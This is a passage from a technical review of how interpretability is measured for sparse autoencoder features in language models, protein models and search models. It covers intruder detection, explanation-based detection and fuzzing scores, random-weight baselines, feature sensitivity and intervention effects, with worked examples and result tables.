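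Showing fewer top words helps a little, but it gives judges less evidence of a theme and raises the chance level, which was 25 percent in the 2022 test by Prouteau and colleagues, who used three. Another option is to omit dimensions with too few active words and report how many were omitted, but then the score no longer describes the whole embedding. Tests on language models can avoid the difficulty by showing passages of text, since even a feature that responds to a single word can do so in many different passages.

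### Whether a model uses the dimension

None of these repairs would show whether a model uses a dimension. A dimension whose top words are all fruits may be clear to a reader even if a classifier that takes the embedding as input gives it no weight. To find out whether the model uses the dimension, a researcher has to change its value and measure how the output changes.

Research on sparse autoencoders trained on language models suggests that a feature can be readable without the model using it. This research uses explanation-based scores, which measure how well a written description of a feature predicts where it is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for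 trained models.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders and tested how well the autoencoders' features could steer a model's writing towards a chosen concept. Autoencoders with higher interpretability scores tended to steer better, but the rank correlation was only 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen autoencoders would steer better about 65 percent of the time. When Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions, the correlation fell to about zero.

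## Intruder detection for sparse autoencoder features

An explanation-based score depends on a written description of a feature, usually from another language model, so a poor description can give a clear feature a low score. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided this problem by returning to the odd-one-out task. They call a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if no short phrase describes it.

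### From words to passages

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An embedding table such as word2vec's has one vector per word, so *bank* has the same vector in *river bank* and *savings bank*. A language model's activations for *bank* differ between the two phrases because they depend on the surrounding text.

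Single activation values are often as hard to interpret as the columns of a dense embedding. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more properties than it has values, so it represents each property as a combination of many values, and these combinations overlap. *From superposition to sparse codes* illustrates the idea with an image model in which adding the vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball gives roughly the vector for a picture of both.

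A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate these mixtures, as SPINE did for word vectors. In the form that *Latent Terms* (2026) describes, it converts an activation vector *h* into a longer vector *z* with no negative values, then rebuilds *h* from *z*. Training minimises:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

Here ĥ is the rebuilt vector, and the second term is the same kind of penalty that NNSE uses to make most values zero. Each entry of *z* is one SAE feature. Sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every vector, whereas an autoencoder computes *z* in a single step, which makes it practical to process billions of tokens. But according to *From superposition to sparse codes*, such a simple encoder can't always find the best sparse solution.

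Paulo and Belrose show the judge whole passages with the active tokens marked, because a list of top words isn't enough to interpret an SAE feature. The five tokens that activate a feature most strongly might all be *bank*, and the list would not show whether the feature responds to the word everywhere or only in passages about rivers. They also found that many features are active on several tokens in a passage, sometimes next to each other, and a list of single words would break up these phrases.

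### How the test works

Paulo and Belrose score a feature as follows:

1. Run the language model and the autoencoder on a large collection of text, and record where the feature is active and how strongly.
2. Sort the activating passages by strength and divide them into ten equal groups, called deciles.
3. Choose a decile at random and draw four passages from it.
4. Add an intruder, which is a passage that activates some other feature but not this one.
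5. Mark the active tokens in the four passages. In the intruder, mark random tokens, using the average number of marks in the other passages, rounded down.
6. Number the five passages and ask a language model which one is the intruder.
7. Repeat this many times, calculate the accuracy for each decile, and average the results.

Every passage is 32 tokens long. The prompt begins with a few solved examples that use invented data. The table matches the elements of this test to those of the word test.

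| Word intrusion test | Intruder detection |
|---|---|
| Dimension of an embedding | SAE feature |
| Word | Passage of 32 tokens with marks |
| Word's value on the dimension | Strength of the feature's activation in the passage |
| Four or five top words | Four passages from the same decile |
| Intruder that ranks low on this dimension and high on another | Passage that activates another feature but not this one |
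| Share of judges or dimensions with a correct answer | Share of correct answers, averaged over deciles |
| Chance level of one in five or one in six | Chance level of one in five |

This intruder rule avoids the problem of tied zeros in sparse embeddings. Paulo and Belrose require only that the feature is inactive in the intruder, so the order of the inactive passages does not matter.

Testing across deciles addresses the objection that judges see only a dimension's most extreme words. A feature that is clear at its strongest activations but meaningless elsewhere would get a perfect score on a test limited to those activations. Across deciles, it would do well in one or two of the ten groups and score little above chance overall.

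Each item uses passages from only one decile, so the test doesn't check whether the deciles share a theme. A feature could respond strongly to song lyrics and weakly to tax law, and a judge could still find every intruder. BERT's neuron 221 similarly responded to different themes in different collections of sentences. Drawing the four passages from four different deciles would make it harder for such a feature to pass.

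Paulo and Belrose also compared deciles by giving Llama 3.1 70B five passages that all activated the same feature, four from one decile and one from another, and asking it to find the odd one out. If most features had a single meaning that was either present or absent, the model should have had to guess. It was right 51 percent of the time when the four passages came from the highest decile and the fifth from the lowest. Strong and weak activations therefore often look different, although the experiment doesn't show whether the weak ones have another theme or none.

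When the four passages came from the lowest decile and the fifth from the highest, accuracy was about 13 percent, which is below chance. The model probably rejected one of the vaguer passages instead because the strongly activating passage was the clearest example of the theme. Judges made a similar mistake with *taxis* in 2009.

### Results on a small language model

The researchers tested autoencoders for SmolLM2 135M, an open language model with 135 million parameters. For each of layers 9, 15, 21 and 27, they trained one autoencoder on the outputs of the MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. These autoencoders keep the 32 largest values for each token and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty on large values. Training used 10 billion tokens.

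The researchers acted as the human judges and tested 56 features, about 14 from each layer. They found 65 percent of the intruders overall and 78 percent in the highest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent.

The scores for single features are imprecise because the human judges saw only about 10 to 20 prompts for each. With 15 prompts, a score of 65 percent has a margin of error of about 24 points. Some features with a true accuracy of 70 percent will score above 80 percent by chance, and others will score only 50. The average over all 56 features is much more precise.

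Accuracy was up to 20 percent higher on passages from the highest activation decile than on those from the lowest, but even in the lowest decile it was well above chance. Accuracy on the most interpretable features stayed above 75 percent at low activations, while accuracy on the others fell more sharply. Testing only the strongest activations would therefore have inflated the scores of the less interpretable features most.

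Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The table gives the Pearson correlations for all five models, each of which answered 100 prompts per feature.

| Language model | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

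With 56 features, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.74 to 0.90, so the first four models are hard to rank. All five models' scores correlated with the human scores far more strongly than ChatGPT's did on topic words, perhaps partly because ChatGPT answered each item only once. Averaging 100 answers removes most of the noise in a feature's score and evens out position bias. Even the scores from Llama 3.1 8B, which found only 27 percent of the intruders, correlated somewhat with the human ones.

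Two people also judged a smaller set of 40 features, with three to five prompts per feature, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87. They probably judged the same prompts, since scores from so few prompts would be very rough and unlikely to correlate this strongly if each person had seen different ones. If so, part of their agreement is about those particular passages rather than the features in general. Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with the two people's scores.

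People mostly scored higher than the language models. Paulo and Belrose consider this good news because it suggests that the models weren't finding obscure patterns that people would miss. But the human judges had an advantage because they had designed the test and could remember a feature from one prompt to the next, while the models started afresh each time. The researchers mixed the features to reduce this effect, but the judges could still have learned from seeing 10 to 20 prompts per feature. The comparison would be fairer with outside judges who each saw a feature only once.

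The intrusion scores agreed less closely with explanation-based scores. Human intrusion accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, in which a model uses a description to decide whether marked tokens activate a feature, and 0.50 with detection, which uses unmarked passages. The marks may explain some of the difference, since fuzzing and intruder detection both show the judge where to look. Many features must rank quite differently under detection and intrusion, so a researcher can't substitute one for the other when selecting individual features.

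### Comparing passages without a language model judge

Paulo and Belrose also propose example embedding scoring, which takes less compute and uses no intruder. A small embedding model with 22 million parameters converts each passage into a vector. The program then checks whether a new activating passage is closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones, and whether a new non-activating passage is closer to the non-activating ones.

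The embedding-based score had a correlation of only 0.48 with human intrusion accuracy. The embedding model represents the passage as a whole and probably doesn't make use of the marks on activating tokens, so the score can miss a feature that depends on one token. The distance ratio can similarly miss a dimension whose words share only one property.

Tests of image models inspired this measure. In the version used in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), people saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of the model and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The study tested nine models and found no sign that larger models or larger training sets produced more interpretable units.

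Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the people in this test with a program. They put the cost of the human experiments at $12,000. Their program uses a separate image network to measure how similar each new image is to the nine strongly activating ones, then picks the new image with the closest match.

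In the early layers of one model, the program's agreement with human choices scored up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse in later layers, which usually respond to more complex patterns. The program was therefore a partial substitute for people at best, and Klindt and colleagues limited most of their analysis to an early layer. There, they found that the top images for directions obtained by clustering the activations were more similar to one another than the top images for single units were.

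They also made the task harder by choosing new images with less extreme activations, and accuracy fell. Sampling by decile applies the same idea to text. Paulo and Belrose say a discussion with David Klindt started their project, and they cite *From superposition to sparse codes*, which he co-wrote, as an inspiration for intruder detection. That paper presents word intrusion and the image tests as versions of one approach, in which people show they understand a unit by completing a task that depends on its meaning.

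Image researchers still use human judges. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about SAE features in six image models. Participants predicted where a feature would be active in a new image, or described what it represented. The models ranked similarly on both tasks. Four general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv3, were less interpretable than models of the same size trained on labelled images. Neither task uses an intruder, so participants can't succeed by picking one that happens to look strange.

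### Choosing an autoencoder for search

Intruder detection can also help developers choose between autoencoders. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on embeddings from a search system that represents each query and document as one vector. Each feature therefore describes a whole text, so there are no active tokens to mark. They compared seven types of autoencoder at several levels of sparsity by measuring how accurately a language model found a non-activating text among activating ones.

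Besides this score, they considered how well each autoencoder rebuilt the embeddings and how well search worked with the rebuilt versions. They chose one with 256 active features per text. Subramanian and colleagues balanced similar goals when they chose SPINE's settings.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether the chosen features mattered to the search system, which an intrusion test doesn't measure. They took the features that a document shared with a query and removed them from the document's embedding, which reduced its similarity to the query on all seven datasets.

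### Features of a protein model

In *Efficient Auto-Interpretability of AI Models in Biology*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied intruder detection to a 2,048-feature autoencoder trained on the activations of Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Each passage is 33 consecutive amino acids from a protein, with the active positions marked, and the judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6.

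In the researchers' first attempt, the judge found only 17 percent of the intruders, even though they had chosen 20 features that each respond to one type of amino acid and should have been easy to recognise. The judge did poorly because they had limited its answers to 16 tokens, which left no room for reasoning, and their program often misread the cut-off replies. With a limit of 512 tokens, accuracy rose to 97 percent. If they had not tested these known features, they could easily have concluded that the autoencoder was uninterpretable.

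Even when the intruder has the right number of marks, placing them at random lets a judge find it without looking at the amino acids. The four genuine passages are each centred on a strong activation, so their middle position is marked, while the intruder's usually isn't. A program given only the marks found 80.4 percent of the intruders. Jedryszek and Crook therefore copied the pattern of marks from another genuine passage onto the intruder, which reduced the program's accuracy to 20.4 percent, almost exactly chance.

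Paulo and Belrose also placed the intruder's marks at random. Their passages may not have had such an obvious centre, but random marks would still tend to be scattered, while real activations fall on adjacent tokens. They don't report a test with the marks alone, so some of their judges' success could come from the spacing of the marks.

### How the threshold changes the count

Jedryszek and Crook scored 141 features from the main sweep, with 24 to 54 trials per feature and a median of 42. The judge's average accuracy was 34 percent, against 20 percent for chance. The number of features that count as interpretable depends heavily on the threshold used.

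| Rule for passing | Correct answers needed in 42 trials | Features that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 0.5 | 21 | 17 of 141 (12%) |
| Better than guessing, by a binomial test at the 5 percent level | 14 | 61 of 141 (43%) |

A feature passes the binomial test if a judge that guessed every time would be unlikely to score as well. If all 141 features were meaningless, no more than about seven would pass on average, so most of the 61 that passed probably have some pattern that the judge can detect. But the pattern may be faint. A judge that guesses whenever it doesn't recognise the pattern can expect to get 14 of 42 trials right by recognising it in only a sixth of them. Even the 0.5 threshold requires recognising it in only three eighths.

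The number of features that pass the binomial test also depends on how many trials the researcher runs on each one. With 1,000 trials per feature, an accuracy of about 22 percent would be enough to pass. With more trials, more features in the same autoencoder would therefore count as "interpretable", even though none had become clearer. A fixed accuracy threshold avoids this, but any particular value is arbitrary. Jedryszek and Crook chose 0.5 in advance as a deliberately strict standard.

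Features that score just below the threshold can still be meaningful. One feature failed with a score of 0.42, but at positions occupied by the two amino acids that commonly bind zinc, it was active at known zinc-binding sites about six times as often as expected. Publishing the full distribution of scores would let readers apply their own threshold.

A feature that passes may also be missing from another autoencoder trained on the same data. Jedryszek and Crook compared their features with those of two more copies trained from different random starting values. Seventeen of the 141 features had close counterparts, and nine of those 17 passed the 0.5 threshold, compared with eight of the other 124. Recurring features were much more likely to be interpretable, but almost half of the interpretable features did not reliably recur.

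### Activation frequency and context

The counts also depend on how often the sampled features are active. Jedryszek and Crook sampled features from the 20th to the 60th percentile of activation frequency, so neither 12 nor 43 percent describes the whole autoencoder. Frequency can affect a feature's score for reasons largely unrelated to whether the feature has a clear theme.

The more often a feature is active, the more likely it is to be active somewhere in the intruder, which makes the intruder invalid. The sampling rule did not prevent this, and it happened in 5.3 percent of trials, mostly with the most frequently active features. Excluding these trials lowered average accuracy only from 34.3 to 33.8 percent. The problem could be larger among the very frequently active features that the sample left out.

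Frequency can also raise a score. If a feature responds mainly to one amino acid, it usually covers more of that amino acid's occurrences when it is active more often. Among the 25 features of this kind, accuracy rose steeply with coverage (correlation 0.77). This is partly because features with broad coverage also respond more consistently at weak activations, so their passages look more alike in the lower deciles. The task doesn't test coverage itself, because a judge can find the intruder without knowing how often the feature ignores the same amino acid elsewhere. Two autoencoders could therefore have different pass rates because one has more frequently active features. Comparing features with similar frequencies would reduce this effect.

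The judge seems to have relied mostly on the type of amino acid marked. Fourteen of the 25 features that respond mainly to one amino acid passed the 0.5 threshold, compared with one of the 111 others that were active often enough to classify. The prompt encouraged this by instructing the judge to consider the identity of the marked amino acids before anything more complex. A simple rule based only on which amino acids are marked also did better on features with broader coverage, with a correlation of 0.72, almost as high as the judge's.

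A feature for zinc-binding cysteines could pass because the judge noticed only that the marked amino acids were cysteines. Testing whether the judge recognises the context would require a harder intruder, such as a passage with a marked cysteine that doesn't bind zinc. Similarly, if a text feature responds to *bank* only when it means a riverbank, the intruder should be a passage about a savings bank with *bank* marked.

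## Scoring features by written explanations

Explanation-based scores, which Paulo and Belrose call the most popular way to evaluate SAE features, usually use two language models. One model, the explainer, is given passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. The other, the scorer, uses that description to predict where the feature is active in other passages.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for neurons, the single units of a network. It used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. OpenAI released explanations of all 307,200 neurons and noted that GPT-4's were still worse than those people wrote. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to SAE features.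 By then, explanations from Llama 3.1 70B scored about as well as human ones.

Their explainer sees 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and the strength of each activation listed. The passages come from a sample of 10 million tokens, which is too small for some features. In one autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15 percent were never active in the sample.

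### Three tests of a description

In simulation, the test that Bills and colleagues devised, the scorer reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature responds to every token of a passage. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the real ones *a*:

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √( Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² )

Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 on the words *she tuned her cello carefully*. If the scorer predicts 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, the correlation is 1, because correlation ignores scale. If it predicts the 6 on *tuned* instead, the correlation is −0.25, even though the prediction is in the right passage and on a related word.

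Detection is an easier task. The scorer receives the description and five shuffled, unmarked passages, and labels each passage 1 if it predicts that the feature is active anywhere in it and 0 otherwise. In their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues test each feature on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 non-activating ones, so random guessing would be right half the time.

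In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In a solved example from the prompt, the description is about positions in American football. Marks on *tight end* are correct, but marks on *about* and *men* in a passage about football coaches are not.

Simulation costs far more than detection or fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the scorer can predict a whole passage at once, and $18,700 if it has to go token by token.

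The tests also measure different things. Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores and 0.73 with detection scores, but detection and simulation scores correlated at only 0.44. One feature that was active on parts of web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily distinguish a marked link from other marked text, but it couldn't predict which parts of the link would activate the feature.

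Another feature, active on verbs such as *is* in certain formal sentences, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Its description referred to verbs that link a subject to further information. This is enough to recognise when the right word is marked, but it doesn't help identify the passages where the feature is active, because nearly any passage contains such a verb.

### A worked example of detection

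Suppose a feature is active in passages about string instruments. A small test uses five activating passages (two about violins and one each about a cello, a harp and a guitar) and five non-activating passages (about a trumpet, a trial, a river, a recipe and a mortgage). The table shows how many of the ten passages a careful scorer would classify correctly with each of three descriptions. In the last column, the five non-activating passages are all about wind instruments instead.

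| Description | Mixed non-activating passages | Wind instruments only |
|---|---|---|
| Violins | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Musical instruments | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| String instruments | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The description *violins* is too narrow and misses three activating passages. *Musical instruments* is too broad, but with mixed passages its only error is the trumpet passage. The feature is the same throughout, so the scores vary only with the wording and the choice of passages.

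Real tests mostly resemble the middle column. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active in less than 0.1 percent of the data, so randomly chosen non-activating passages are seldom close to a feature's theme. They suggest drawing harder passages from similar features. The harder intruders proposed above for a *riverbank* feature serve the same purpose.

Detection was still in use in 2026, when *Sparse Transformer* applied it to a language model whose neurons are sparse by design, so that no autoencoder is needed. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o mini wrote a description and then used it to sort ten activating and ten silent passages. The sparse model scored 0.866, a dense model of the same width scored 0.667, and a dense model that predicted text as well as the sparse one scored 0.605. The selection of activating passages favoured strong activations, so the scores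 are less informative about weak ones.

### When the description is at fault

Detection and intruder detection both score a judge's guess against a hidden answer, but only detection relies on a description of the feature. If the description is wrong, even a perfect judge will do badly.

Two features that Paulo and colleagues discuss show how much this can matter. For each, the explainer wrote one description from the passages that activated the feature most strongly and another from passages across the whole range of activation strengths.

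| Feature | Passages behind the description | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Strongest only | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Buffers | Whole range | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Food | Strongest only | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The strongest passages for the first feature were about buffers that separate or protect things. Weaker ones included *buff* and the television character Buffy, which the narrow description left out. For the second feature, the wider range led to a mistaken explanation about prepositions and articles, with no mention of food. A researcher who saw only the score of 0.54 would probably dismiss this feature as meaningless.

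Descriptions from the wider range did better on average, but the food feature shows that no single rule for choosing passages works every time. Writing several descriptions and keeping the best one would help, provided the final score comes from fresh passages. A low score would still not rule out a better description.

The human check of these scores has the same limitation. People rated how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. These correlations are evidence that the scores identify good descriptions, but they don't show that features with low scores are hard to understand.

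### Inheritance and resemblance

The similarity between the two kinds of test does not mean that one came from the other. For intruder detection, however, Paulo and Belrose write that the 2009 word task of Chang and colleagues inspired theirs, and they also cite its use on SPINE.

Paulo and colleagues instead present detection and fuzzing as alternatives to simulation that need less compute, and they do not cite the 2009 paper. Classifiers are ordinarily tested with the correct labels hidden, so the similarity does not require a shared origin. The documented history of detection and fuzzing goes back to the simulation of neurons in 2023.

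### Passages that a feature ignores

A description can fit every passage that activates a feature but also fit passages that don't. Suppose 0.2 percent of passages mention watermelons, and a feature is active in only half of those. Among 100 random non-activating passages, an average of 0.1 would mention watermelons. The description *watermelons* would therefore score close to 100 percent on detection, even though the feature is inactive in half of the passages that mention them. Intruder detection would rarely reveal this problem either.

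In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collect 15 short passages that activate a feature and ask GPT-4.1 mini to write ten new texts like them. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it.

The prompt contains no description, so a poor description can't affect the result. In early trials, adding a description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues read samples and concluded that some descriptions were too general.

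Researchers drew 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 2,061 were active often enough to test and stayed active when the researchers shortened the passages. Sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with an explanation-based score. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on explanations, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

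Chance can't account for most of these cases. Average sensitivity in autoencoders of this size was about 0.86. If every feature had exactly that sensitivity and was tested on ten texts, about ten of the 1,347 features would score 0.5 or less, and practically none would score 0.2 or less.

Some generated texts failed to activate their feature, but probably not because they were poor imitations of the passages that did. Annotators compared texts with a feature's activating passages without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 percent of these failed texts "indistinguishable" from the activating passages, and gave real activating passages the same rating 83 percent of the time. The check covered only 62 failed texts.

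Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The 82 features are about 6 percent of the high-scoring ones, so poor sensitivity is not typical of the features they tested. How common it is in the whole autoencoder is uncertain because nearly four fifths of the sampled features did not qualify for the test.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra because the autoencoder has a separate algebra feature and training for sparsity discourages using both.

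### Controls with random weights

A trained system's score means more if an untrained one scores much lower. Paulo and colleagues tested an autoencoder with random weights on a trained language model. Its median scores were 0.54 on detection and 0.55 on fuzzing, compared with 0.74 and 0.76 for a trained autoencoder. Descriptions assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both.

When Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead, scores were often about as high as for trained models. They tested Pythia models of many sizes and randomised the weights in several ways. One likely reason is that a random network still carries information about which word it received. An autoencoder can turn this information into features for single words, which are easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing about language.

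*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests baselines in which either the directions of the features or their patterns of activation stay random while the rest of the autoencoder is trained. These baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

The three results are compatible. A completely untrained autoencoder produces features that are hard to describe, but a little structure in the input, or training only some parts, can be enough to produce readable ones. The same is probably true of intrusion scores, since a judge can easily find the intruder when the other four passages all have the same word marked. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running random baselines and measuring how abstract the features are.

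Other kinds of score may separate trained from untrained systems better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained image autoencoders with untrained ones and with random activations. Only the paper's own measures, including one that matches features to annotated concepts, clearly distinguished them. The matching measure requires a list of concepts in advance, as do the category-based scores for word embeddings.

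### What happens when someone changes the feature

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test explanations of the text that activates a feature, but some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple theme, and its detection score was 0.6.

They therefore proposed intervention scoring. The language model writes one continuation normally and another while the researchers change the feature. The score measures how much more probability the scorer assigns to the description after reading the changed text than after reading the normal text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a low explanation-based score can mean that the researcher described what activates the feature instead of how it affects the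 output.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examine a related problem in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by using correlations and similar statistics to check which ones are active when it occurs. They then change those features and expect the behaviour to change.

A simplified version of one of the paper's examples shows why this can fail. Suppose two features are always equally active, but the model's output depends only on the second. Both have the same correlation with the output, yet changing the first doesn't affect it. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that data from natural prompts can show how the output responds to only the variation in activations that those prompts contain. If an intervention changes the activations in another direction, the observed data generally can't determine the size of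 its effect, or even whether the output will rise or fall.

They tested the practical consequences on four language models with eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and simple addition. When they switched off single features, the model's gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in activations) correctly predicted the direction of the change in output in 91 to 97 percent of cases. A linear fit to the observed activations did so in 17 to 35 percent.

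The second range is below 50 percent partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. The linear fit used only the last position in the prompt, so it predicted no effect for features active only at earlier positions. The range therefore does not show that the method usually predicts the wrong direction.

The study did not test explanation-based or intrusion scores, but the example of the two features applies to them too. Both features would be active in the same passages, so they could have the same description and the same scores on detection, fuzzing and intruder detection. These tests therefore could not show which one the model uses.

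### Whether the same features come back

Researchers who report a feature as a discovery about a language model also want to find it again when they train a new autoencoder. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as a strict match only if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 for both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back.

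For BatchTopK autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, strict matches rose from 2 percent with 5 million training tokens to 17 percent with 25 million and 29 percent with 50 million. The explanation-based score rose by only 0.02 to 0.05 over the same range in the four BatchTopK settings for this model. In two of them, the version trained on 50 million tokens scored higher than the one trained on 500 million.

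An autoencoder can therefore have features that are easy to describe but mostly don't match those of a better-trained copy. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned substantially different features from different starting points, so 100 percent is not a suitable benchmark for the strict figures. Their steady rise from 2 to 29 percent is more informative than the remaining gap to 100 percent.

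They also found that training autoencoders on activations chosen to be as different as possible from one another gave a higher explanation-based score than training on randomly selected ones in 79 percent of comparisons. However, these autoencoders generally reconstructed the original activations less accurately, so choosing an autoencoder by this score alone could favour features that are easy to describe over an accurate account of the model's activations.

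### What words add, and what they can lose

With written descriptions, a researcher can search an autoencoder with a million features for those related to medical advice. Intrusion scores don't allow this, since a feature for medicine and one for football might both score 90 percent. Researchers can also test a description, for example by writing new passages that should activate the feature. If two features have the same description, researchers can check whether they are near-duplicates.

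Using one description for all ten deciles also tests whether a feature's strong and weak activations share a theme, which intruder detection within single deciles does not test. If a feature responds strongly to song lyrics and weakly to tax law, a description that mentions only song lyrics would fail on the tax passages. A description that mentions both could score well, but readers would see from it that the feature has two themes.

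An intrusion score is more useful when people can recognise a theme but struggle to name it. The label *shall* from *Word Equations* would not help a scorer much, but a judge who saw *henceforth, herein* and *hereby* could still identify *bicycle* as the intruder.

If judges find the intruder but the description fails, researchers can first try a new description, perhaps written from different passages. If several careful attempts also fail, the passages may share something that people can see but can't easily describe.
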